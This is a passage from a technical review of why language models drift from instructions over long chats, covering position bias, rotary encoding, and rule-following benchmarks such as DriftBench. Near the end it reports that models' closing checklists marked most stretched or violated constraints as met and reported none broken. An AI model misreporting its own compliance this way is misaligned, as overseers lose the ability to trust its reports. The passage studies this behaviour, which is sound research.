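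The steering experiments leave out the second change. Zeng and colleagues weakened the instruction a model tended to follow, but they strengthened the competing one at the same time. Xiang's test in multi-turn conversations came closer to matching the boost in attention to the loss, since one version of the boost grew with the length of the context. That version raised adherence no more than a constant boost with the same average. We would expect this if extra attention simply helps, though decay could still have some effect.

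## Whether the neglect of middle positions is built in or learned

Models have often used information in the middle of a long text less well than information near its beginning or end. Transformers tend toward this pattern before any training, but training can strengthen or remove it. The pattern does little to explain why a model breaks its system prompt, because the system prompt usually comes first.

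### The 2023 finding and newer models

The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment reported in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and changed only that passage's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst score was below the 56.1% it got with no passages at all.

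Even then, some models did not show the effect on some tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked for one entry from a list of up to 300 random codes, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. More recently, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple factual questions accurately wherever the fact appears, even when the context window is almost full. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) found that the pattern can also change with input length.

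Position still has a large effect on performance in tasks that need reasoning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school math problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. The table shows some of their results at 64,000 tokens, with solved math problems as the other text.

| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
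|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% |

MiMo-v2-Flash is an older model. The other four are newer, but they all did 16 to 56 points worse in the middle when the surrounding problems had no solutions. In tests with unrelated prose, three of five older models stayed within 4 points of their accuracy at the end at every length, while Qwen 2.5-7B lost about 30 points in the longer texts.

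The kind of surrounding text matters as much as the position. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent position effect may partly be interference from similar text. They also never put the problem at the beginning, so a model that simply favored recent text could produce the same results.

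The experiments partly separated the effect of repetition from that of position. In 8,000-token contexts where other unsolved problems surrounded the target problem, MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved 44% of the problems that appeared once in the middle, 68% of those that appeared twice in the middle, and all of those that appeared once in the middle and once at the end. A second copy therefore helped in either position, but it helped more at the end.

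### Why an untrained transformer favors the ends

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the preference for early text to the causal mask. Later tokens can pass on what they take from earlier ones, so the earliest tokens have the largest number of indirect routes to the end of the text.

Three tokens are enough to show this. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token's vector is unchanged, the second is half first and half second, and the third is a third of each. In the second layer, the last token averages these three vectors, so the original tokens contribute:

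- first token: ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/18
- middle token: ⅓ × (½ + ⅓) = 5/18
- last token: ⅓ × ⅓ = 2/18

This calculation leaves out the residual connection. To include it, suppose each new vector is half the old one and half the attention average. After two layers, the last token's vector is then a quarter its original self, half the one-layer average and a quarter the two-layer average:

- first token: ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × 11/18 = 23/72
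- middle token: ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × 5/18 = 17/72
- last token: ¼ + ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × 2/18 = 32/72

The middle token now has the least influence, so plotting influence by position gives a small U. The calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean or on training.

Whether the U survives in a deeper network depends on how much attention contributes to the mix in each layer. The next table continues the calculation.

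| Layers | Attention's part in each layer | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | Half | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | All | 99.8% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | Half | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | A tenth | 30% | 19% | 50% |

In a network with only attention, the first token gains almost all the influence as the number of layers grows. Wu and colleagues proved this for any such network with bounded weights. Real models have dozens of layers, but their first token does not dominate in this way. Adding a residual connection with a half share only delays the effect, and the U-shape is gone by the fourth layer. The U-shape can last only if attention makes a fairly small change to the running total in each layer.

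### From three tokens to whole texts

Chowdhury worked out the curve for long texts. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text, so that x = 0.5 is halfway. With H layers of even attention and no residual connections, a token's influence on the end of the text is proportional to

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the input has 6.6 times the influence of one halfway through, and with four layers it has about 290 times. Residual connections raise the influence of the middle and add a spike at the last token.

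The formula closely matched measurements on a randomly initialized 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's rotary encoding made almost no difference, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction for a rotation to change.

However, this theory predicts a spike in influence only at the last token. With ten tokens, two layers and half-and-half mixing, the first token has 12% of the influence, the fifth 7%, the ninth 6% and the tenth 30%. The lowest point is therefore just before the end, not in the middle, and an instruction in the user's latest message would be close to it. So the theory explains the advantage of the beginning better than the advantage of recent text. In a trained Qwen2 model, Chowdhury found high influence across the last 10% to 15% of the text, and attributes this wider spread to training.

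Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add a third factor. The causal mask favors early tokens, while residual connections and a positional encoding that lowers attention with distance favor late ones. The researchers used the sizes of the vectors to estimate how much attention contributes to each layer of ten trained models. They then multiplied the layers together, much as in the table above, to predict how much influence each position would have.

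To check the predictions, they measured how much a small change to each token's vector affected the probability of the model's next token. They tested 30 combinations of model and text collection, mostly with texts of 256 tokens. They then calculated how far influence would have to move along the text for the predicted curve to match the measured one. The average distance was 62% of the text's length with attention alone, 60% with half-and-half mixing, and 9% with the estimated mixing.

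Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular because the mixing values come from trained models. This is fair, since training could have set those values to suit the text. But for five of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed everything from the attention scores except the mask and a fixed penalty for distance, and their predictions were still within 2% to 15% of the text's length. A U-shaped curve in these models therefore doesn't require word meanings or learned associations.

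These results don't show that low influence causes wrong answers. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that question to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that measured influence equals retrieval accuracy. Other derivations are further from practice. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, ran simulations with 48 positions and vectors of four numbers. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) uses a simplified model that is rigorously justified at the start of training.

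### Training models from scratch on lists

If the U came only from the design, models with that design should show it regardless of training. Salvatore and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B to recall items from lists of 64 nouns. In one task, called free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items. They also trained models on both tasks together.

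| Training | GPT-2 models | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Nearly perfect recall, usually starting from the first items | The same |
| Last few items | Better recall closer to the end | The same |
| Both | U-shaped recall of the whole list | Nearly perfect recall, starting from either end |

The first row is evidence against a strict architectural limit, at least for lists of this length. All three models have a causal mask and residual connections, yet they learned to recall the middle of the list almost perfectly. GPT-2's recall of the middle got worse only when the training also put extra weight on the end.

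Training explains the end of the U-shaped curve better than the beginning. Both tasks required the last seven items, so the models had more practice with them. But neither task required the first items more often than the middle ones, so the advantage of the first items needs another explanation.

Salvatore and colleagues trained a recurrent network and T5 to recall a whole list. The recurrent network, which reads in one direction, recalled the beginning best. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. They conclude that a model favors the beginning only if it must recall the whole list and is designed to read in one direction, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues had also found that encoder-decoder models like T5 were fairly insensitive to position, but only in texts no longer than those in their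 training. On longer texts, these models also did worse with information in the middle than at the beginning or end.

To disrupt the attention sinks, Salvatore and colleagues applied dropout, which randomly switches off connections, to layers where the first token received an average attention weight above 0.8. In models that had to recall the whole list, recall fell most for the first item. Models that had to recall only the last few items showed no significant change.

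In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, this disruption removed the U-shaped recall curve by making recall worse at the beginning and across the rest of the list, including the middle. The sinks therefore seem to support recall of the beginning in these models. The experiment gives no sign that they take attention away from the middle, although a token with a large attention weight and little content might be expected to do so.

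Salvatore and colleagues got similar results when models had to continue a sequence of symbols from the list, which is closer to ordinary language-model training. GPT-2 again had a clear U-shaped curve after mixed training, and Llama had a much shallower one. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that larger or more complex models neglect the middle less. But Llama also uses a different positional encoding from GPT-2, so size may not be the reason.

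### A tilt that training can keep or remove

These results fit together if the design makes some preferences easier to learn and the training determines which of them are useful. Wu and colleagues saw this in small attention-only networks that had to match an item to one of eight labeled examples. When the right example was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored earlier positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly, but they didn't show a U-shaped preference for both the beginning and the end.

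The network favored both ends over the middle only when it had a positional encoding and the right example in training was first half the time and last the other half. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, it learned to favor the first position but not the last. That design thus made a preference for the last position hard to learn, but whether the network neglected the middle still depended on the training data.

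Chowdhury's comparison of Qwen2 before and after training can also support the view that the neglect is partly learned. In the untrained network, the most influential positions had roughly 100 times as much influence as the least influential. After training, they had about 1,000 times as much. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training leaves the architectural pattern in place. But the ratio also grew tenfold, and training on ordinary text could cause that increase if recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

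Chowdhury expects the valley to persist because the training signal from middle positions is also weaker, so the model learns to use them more slowly. Weight sharing weakens this argument. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so what it learns at one position can help it at another. A direct test would be to repeat the whole-list training and record when each position reaches, say, 90% recall. If the tilt makes the middle harder to learn, middle items should reach that level last, even if recall ends up nearly perfect at every position.

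Chowdhury suggests overcoming the bias with training that gives extra weight to middle positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, did not show the bias on simple questions, whether because of its design or its training.

### Whether the pattern applies to rules

Recalling a fact differs from following a rule. In the experiment with Wikipedia passages, the question at the end identifies the fact to look for, but a request to compare four suppliers doesn't refer to an earlier instruction such as "no bullet points". The model also needs the fact only once, while it may have to apply a rule at any point in any reply.

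How well a model follows a rule can depend heavily on when the rule applies. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models still follow formatting rules during a demanding task. Adherence to a rule about the reply's closing words fell by 50% in a DeepSeek model. Adherence to bans on commas or certain words barely changed. The paper suggests that a model can apply a ban at every new word, but can apply a rule about the ending only after writing hundreds of tokens.

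A system prompt normally comes first, where all three theories predict strong influence. If neglect of middle positions were the main problem, models should follow system prompts better than rules from the middle of a conversation. But this prediction only concerns how positions compare within one text, so a system prompt in the best position can still lose influence through dilution as the chat grows.

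An instruction's position in a list has no consistent effect on whether models follow it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that in lists of up to ten instructions, models generally followed the middle ones at least as often as the first or last. In longer lists, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed early constraints more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better with later ones. The paper suggests that similarities in architecture may explain why these three behave alike. If so, the causal mask can't be the similarity responsible, because models that favor early constraints have it too.

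Being first helps less when a later instruction conflicts with the system prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared bare conflicting instructions with the same instructions inside realistic prompts, files and notes. In the realistic version, the later instruction won more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, an operator's instruction that came first won 76% to 85% of the time in the bare version and 46% to 70% in the realistic version. The paper suggests that a middle position may be part of the reason, since the operator's rule in the realistic version is one sentence partway through a long prompt. But models may also treat a later instruction as an update, which would give it an advantage regardless of how well they use early text.

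Even when instructions don't conflict, what a rule says can matter more than where it appears. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) put the same instructions in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool description, or repeated them, and found that their content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as their placement. Xu and colleagues found that models broke constraints from the opening message no more often than those given just before the final reply. This doesn't settle whether position matters, because a U-shaped position effect would favor both the beginning and the end of the conversation.

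The closest test of whether models follow a standing rule less often when it is in the middle than at either end comes from coding agents. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 250-line file of project guidelines, including a rule to begin every function with a certain comment. Without this rule, the model never wrote the comment. McMillan put the rule in five places and ran 50 coding sessions with each.

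| Place of the rule | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Line 2 | 67.7% |
| Line 63 | 63.2% |
| Line 128 | 64.0% |
| Line 187 | 64.0% |
| Line 250 | 61.8% |

The results show no sign of a U-shaped pattern, and the differences between positions are small enough to be chance. The experiment could have missed an effect of less than about 6 points. It also moved the rule only within a file that the agent reads at the start of a session, so every position was early compared with the code that followed. To test the middle of a conversation, researchers would have to give the same rule at turn 1, turn 8 or turn 15 of otherwise identical chats.

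Adherence changed much more within a session. On average, each further function the agent wrote had about 5.6% lower odds of including the comment. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. In the dashboard-building task, 98% of the first three functions in component files had the comment, but the share fell to 66% for the 4th to 15th functions and 14% for the 16th to 23rd. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. The rule stayed on the same line throughout each session, but by the later functions the agent had written more code since reading it, including functions without the comment.

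## Whether distance by itself weakens an instruction

As a chat grows, an instruction from turn 1 gets further from the reply. One version of the position explanation is that this distance weakens the instruction because of how the model encodes position. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, doesn't force attention to fall with distance. But in one experiment, two open models solved far fewer problems when a long gap separated the facts from the question, even though the models couldn't attend to anything in the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the encoding or the training caused the drop.

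### How rotary encoding represents distance

Rotary encoding divides a head's query and key vectors into pairs of numbers. In Google's Gemma 7B, each vector has 256 numbers, so it has 128 pairs. Each pair defines an arrow on a flat surface. Before the head compares a query with a key, it turns every arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle = position × base^(−2(i−1)/d)

Here i is the number of the pair, d is the length of the vector, and the base is a constant, originally 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the last by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

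The attention score is the sum of the contributions from all the pairs. Each pair contributes the product of its two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query is at position 5,000 and the key at 4,900, both arrows have turned, but only the 100-token difference changes the angle between them. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

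The table shows what one pair contributes at two distances if both arrows have length 2.

| Pair | 100 tokens apart | 10,000 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, arrows aligned before turning | 3.45 | −3.81 |
| Slow, arrows aligned before turning | 4.00 | 2.16 |
| Slow, key one radian ahead before turning | 2.19 | 4.00 |

The fast pair is very sensitive to position, and its contribution is down to 0.41 at 102 tokens. A head can use such pairs to find the previous token, for example, but they are poor at matching content over long distances. The slow pair changes little over 100 tokens. In the last row, its contribution rises with distance. A model could learn an arrangement like this because training sets the matrices that produce queries and keys.

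### Whether scores must fall with distance

Jianlin Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encoding, argued that it usefully reduces attention to distant tokens. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports this by calculating that the average attention score is proportional to the average cosine over all the pairs of dimensions. With a base of 10,000, that average cosine falls from 1 at distance zero to roughly 0.7 at 10 tokens, 0.4 at 100, 0.2 at 1,000 and zero at 10,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) also lists weakening over distance among the limits on long contexts.

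Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, object that this argument assumes queries and keys start out aligned. They prove that if the numbers in the queries and keys are random and average zero, the expected score is zero at every distance, so there is nothing to decay. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at that distance. Liu and colleagues reply that they analyzed averages, while the objection concerns individual cases. This answers the second proof but not the first, which is also about an average.

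*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) makes a more careful version of the claim, that a model's ability to give more attention to similar tokens than to random ones declines with distance. This would matter for instructions because they need higher attention scores than the surrounding text to keep their share of attention.

But averaging over all the pairs weights them equally, and trained models don't. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's queries and keys are generally longest in the slow pairs, which therefore have the most influence on the score. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, so its slowest pair turns by about 0.02 radians over 10,000 tokens. For an aligned key, that reduces the pair's contribution by less than 0.1%.

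Developers can also leave some pairs unrotated, so that they match content equally well at any distance. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch and left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in one of them. That model's perplexity on one dataset was 4.44, compared with 4.46 for standard rotary encoding and 4.86 for no rotation. Leaving out some rotation therefore did no harm in contexts of 8,000 tokens, but contexts that short can't show whether it helps over long distances.

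The Pythia models rotate only a quarter of their dimensions, yet Xiang found that the prompt's trace faded in one of them too, so rotation is unlikely to be the whole reason. Chen, Lv and colleagues found in *HoPE* that attention in trained models decays only over short distances and forms a U-shape over the whole text, which also conflicts with a steady decline.

### Proposed limits on context length

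Recent theory suggests that attention scores instead become unreliable over long distances. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the context grows, rotary attention becomes no more likely to favor near tokens than much more distant ones. A head may also score one token above another at one position but below it at a different position. The probability of each failure approaches one half. On this account, distance doesn't systematically disadvantage an old instruction, but a head may fail to score it as relevant at some distances. A larger rotary base makes tokens easier to distinguish but positions harder.

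In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for individual heads, using queries and keys from trained models. They treat the fast pairs' total contribution as random noise with a standard deviation of U/√2, where U measures the size of that contribution. If the slow pairs favor an instruction over some other token by 3 points, the noise reverses this preference at about 1.7% of distances when U is 2 and about 14% when U is 4. Weakening the fast pairs would prevent these reversals, but the head needs them to distinguish neighboring tokens.

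More pairs count as fast in a longer context, because even a slow pair eventually completes many turns. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two tokens can't be both stable and sensitive to position beyond some context length. This limit applies to one comparison in one head, so a model could still use some heads for content and others for position.

They tested a repair on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 49 long-context task settings. Reversals were the main problem in reasoning tasks, and poor sensitivity to position was the main problem in tasks that required finding one item among similar ones. They therefore weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation for half of the settings, and strengthened them for the other half. Accuracy improved in 31 settings with Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 with Llama, by up to 25.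 These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried several strengths on the same examples and reported the best one for each setting.

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, proposes a minimum base for each model:

base ≥ L / arccos(0.95^(1/N))

where L is the context length and N the number of layers. The idea is that the slowest pair must stay nearly aligned over the whole context, and that any misalignment multiplies from layer to layer.

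| Model | Layers | Context length | Base | Liu's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 72,394 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8,000 | 500,000 | 144,785 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 32 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 | 579,145 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60 | 128,000 | 400,000 | 3,170,586 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 128,000 | 6,400,000 | 3,195,319 |

The DeepSeek bases are approximate and include an adjustment for long contexts. Models can still work below the minimum. Llama 2 was well below it but worked at its full context length, and Liu calls such early Llama models "marginal but operational".

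The multiplication across layers is also doubtful. Each layer rotates only the queries and keys it computes, not the residual stream, so the next layer doesn't inherit the rotation. Liu's claim that a 96-layer model can't handle a million tokens depends on this multiplication, which raises the minimum base from about 3.3 million to about 32 million. Liu argues that 32-bit arithmetic allows a base of at most 8.4 million. Without the multiplication, the minimum would be below that maximum, and the limit Liu claims at a million tokens would disappear.

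### Facts, a gap and a question

The best evidence that distance can do harm comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, solving school math problems, answering multiple-choice questions and writing code. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which accepts 128,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which accepts 32,000.

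In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With essays as padding, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The paper's title overstates the general result, because Mistral's recitation of the same problems fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did.

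Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, which should distract a model less. Next, they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence and question in the same positions. In another version, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence came directly before the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

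| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked padding between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| Llama, math | 88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Llama, code | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |
| Mistral, sums | 68% | −66 | −28 | −34 | −17 |
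| Mistral, math | 71% | −34 | −30 | −15 | −8 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54% | −20 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Mistral, code | 35% | −35 | −11 | −8 | −10 |

Masked padding tokens are left out of the softmax, so they can't dilute attention. With rotary embeddings, position affects attention scores only through the relative distance between tokens, so the gap changes the comparisons between the evidence and the question but not those within either one.

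The last column shows the reverse case, in which the distance stays short but the model can attend to the spaces. Accuracy fell there too, so distance isn't the only cause. In seven of the eight rows, however, the masked gap lowered accuracy more than the visible spaces before the evidence did. Du and colleagues ran each test only once, and some results don't change steadily with length. Llama lost 35 points on sums with masked padding at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000 and 70 at 26,250.

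A gap of 3,750 masked tokens, which is closer to the length of an ordinary chat, lowered Llama's score by 2 to 11 points and Mistral's by 2 to 7. Any effect of distance in a sixteen-turn conversation may therefore be much smaller than one would expect from the table.

Closed models did much better, although outside researchers could test them only with visible padding. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. GPT-4o lost 7 points on math, 1 on multiple choice and 3 on code. Gemini gained 6 points on math but lost 4 on multiple choice and 2 on code.

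The results for Claude are hard to use. The paper gives the version as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, and Claude's figures for sums are identical to those for code, which suggests a copying error. Claude's multiple-choice score also fell by 67.6 points, to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so Claude may often have failed to give an answer in the required form.

### Encoding or training

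The masked test changes the distance, but it can't show why the distance matters. The rotations may make it hard for any trained model to connect the question with evidence 30,000 tokens away, or these two models may have had too little training at such distances.

Mohsin and colleagues describe this shortage of training at long distances. In one large collection of training text, less than 20% of token pairs within a 2,048-token window were more than half the window apart. Much of the shortage arises because any text has more token pairs that are close together than far apart. Even if every text filled the window, only 25% of the pairs would be more than half the window apart. But training at short distances could also help at long ones, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

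Training also affects how a model uses the encoding. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* links the rotation speeds a model relies on to the distances that matter in its training data. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), rotation can disrupt the attention sink when a text is longer than those in training. The paper's remedy applies fast rotation to only some dimensions, so that the relevant conditions already occur during training. This failure probably doesn't explain the results for Llama and Mistral, because both accept longer inputs than the test used.

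Masking also gives models an unfamiliar kind of input, because ordinary text doesn't contain thousands of empty positions. At the start of the question, an attention head that uses the previous few tokens has none available. Llama lost 20 points on math with masked padding and 7 with visible spaces. On code, it lost 50 points with masked padding and 32 with spaces. If masking only removed distractions, it should have done no more harm than visible spaces, so some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar gap and not from the distance.

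Researchers could separate these causes by training copies of the same model on short problems with masked gaps of many sizes, then testing them on new problems. If accuracy recovered, the original models had too little training on such gaps. If it didn't, researchers could repeat the training with some pairs unrotated. If that improved accuracy, it would suggest that the encoding was the cause.

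### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On math problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without padding, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input. For GPT-4o, the gains on two sets of document questions were at most 4 points.

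The remedy removes the padding and the distance together, so its success doesn't show which was the cause. It would also be hard to use in a chat, because a model given only "no bullet points" and the latest request would lose the earlier discussion of the four suppliers, which it may need for the report.

### From solving problems to keeping rules

The masked test covers only two open models from 2024, and the evidence on newer models comes from different tests. Zhang and colleagues' results for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 suggest that some 2026 models can use text from tens of thousands of tokens back. But each math problem in that experiment stayed in one piece, so the models didn't have to connect a distant fact with a separate question.

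All of these tasks ask the model to solve a problem rather than follow a standing rule. To add three of 50 numbers, a model has to find the right ones among many similar entries. An instruction such as "No bullet points" has less similar text around it, and the model may not need to retrieve its exact words. In a real chat, later tokens can also carry the instruction forward. Masking prevents this because the model can't attend to anything in the gap, so using information from before a masked gap may be harder than using it after a conversation of the same length. The tests may be easier in another respect, because their questions point to the evidence, while a new request in a chat rarely points to an old rule.

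Researchers could apply the same method to a rule. They would put "no bullet points" before a masked gap, ask for the supplier report after it, and compare the rate of bullet points at gaps of 0, 4,000 and 30,000 tokens. They should also run each version without the rule, since an unfamiliar gap could itself change the model's formatting.

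## Rules a model can recite and still breaks

A model that breaks a rule can often still recite it word for word, so the failure can't be due to losing the rule's text. Experiments from 2026 suggest that many of these failures happen when a later request, or the model's usual way of answering, outweighs the rule.

### Thirty-eight research briefs

Kruthof built DriftBench, a set of 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief gives an objective, five to eight hard constraints (a budget cap or a minimum sample size, for example) and three to five banned moves. Seven models wrote proposals from the briefs under four conditions, giving 2,116 scored runs:

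- a single reply
- six turns in which the user mostly says "Continue."
- six turns in which the user asks for improvements, such as "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible"
- the same requests for improvements, with two added pauses to review the brief

The system prompt always told the model to refuse any change that would violate a hard constraint. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves exactly. A judge model then scored the final proposal for adherence from 0 to 4, where 4 meant it fully met every constraint. The knows-but-violates rate is the share of runs in which the last recital was at least 80% accurate but the final proposal scored below 4.

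The last recitals were 97.3% accurate on average. Only recitals by Gemini 3.1 Pro that had hit an output limit scored below 80%, and they passed when Kruthof raised the limit. Since nearly every run passes the recital test, the knows-but-violates rate is in practice the share of runs with an imperfect proposal.

| Model | "Continue.", Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 as judge |
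|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6% | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not scored | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure for "Continue." may be slightly low, because it leaves out runs with a shortened recital.)

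The rates depend so much on the judge because most proposals scored 3 or 4, on either side of the cutoff. With Opus as judge, 91.1% of the knows-but-violates cases scored exactly 3, which means the proposal stretched one constraint or handled it ambiguously but clearly violated none. A single stretched constraint also makes the whole run count as a failure. Under pressure, Llama-3.3-70B failed 15.2% of individual constraints, and the other models failed between 2.6% and 7.6%.

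Human raters found more outright violations than the judge models did. They rated 109 of the runs without knowing the model or the condition, and found at least one violation in 7.7% of single replies, 21.4% of "Continue." runs and 36.6% of runs under pressure. On 486 constraints that both humans and a judge model checked, the humans marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. One possible reason is that the judge also read the model's own closing checklist, which Kruthof had removed from the raters' copies. The human figures are rough because only 14 of the rated runs were "Continue." runs and the three raters disagreed, flagging 31, 46 and 86 violations in the same set of 55 proposals.

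The checklists did not help find failures. In the commercial models' runs under pressure, with and without the pauses, the judge found 282 stretched or violated constraints. In their final checklists, the models listed 229 of these, marked 223 as met and reported none as broken.

### What a correct recital rules out

In one of Kruthof's examples, the brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal, before the user had asked for any improvement, and kept that figure in every later checklist. It recited the correct figure after turn 5, but two earlier recitals gave 1,000, so the model may have been copying from its own proposals as well as from the brief.

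The correct recitals rule out truncation, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window. Attention dilution is still possible, because the request to recite the rules directs the model's attention to them. Kruthof likewise says the probe measures "availability under direct elicitation, not weighting during generation".

Other results from DriftBench are better evidence against dilution. Across all seven models, 33.2% of single replies, with no earlier conversation, fell short of full adherence, compared with 31.3% of "Continue." runs and 53.2% of runs under pressure. Extra turns alone therefore did no measurable harm. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that models keep track of constraints over four to ten turns.

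Kruthof also scored every turn for two models, using 38 runs each. Under pressure, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals that fell short rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, then only to 86.8% at turn 5. Most of the increase came with the first request for improvement, whereas a growing context should cause a more gradual one. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed under the same requests. The gap between pressure and "Continue." also remained when Kruthof controlled for total tokens. The user's request therefore mattered more than the amount of text, at least in conversations that averaged between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens, depending on the model.

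In some of these failures, the model may have been trying to resolve a conflict. A user who sets a tight budget and later asks for another component may have made incompatible requests. The system prompt covered this case with an instruction to point out the conflict and refuse. The final message openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of the 282 failures above.

Reciting rules almost perfectly is also easier when the rules never change. DriftBench keeps the brief in one block, so the model only has to copy it. Varshney and Yadav tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in conversations where users added and revoked rules, and asked it to list the rules in force before each answer. The list was fully correct 0.3% of the time. The model left out some rules and invented others, and it followed the rules less well than when it wrote no list. When rules change, a small model can have trouble even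 working out which ones apply.

Having a model recite a rule also doesn't measure how much the rule affects its reply. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) measures that effect directly and tests for the opposite failure, in which a rule still shapes replies after the user has revoked it.

### Finding a rule inside the model

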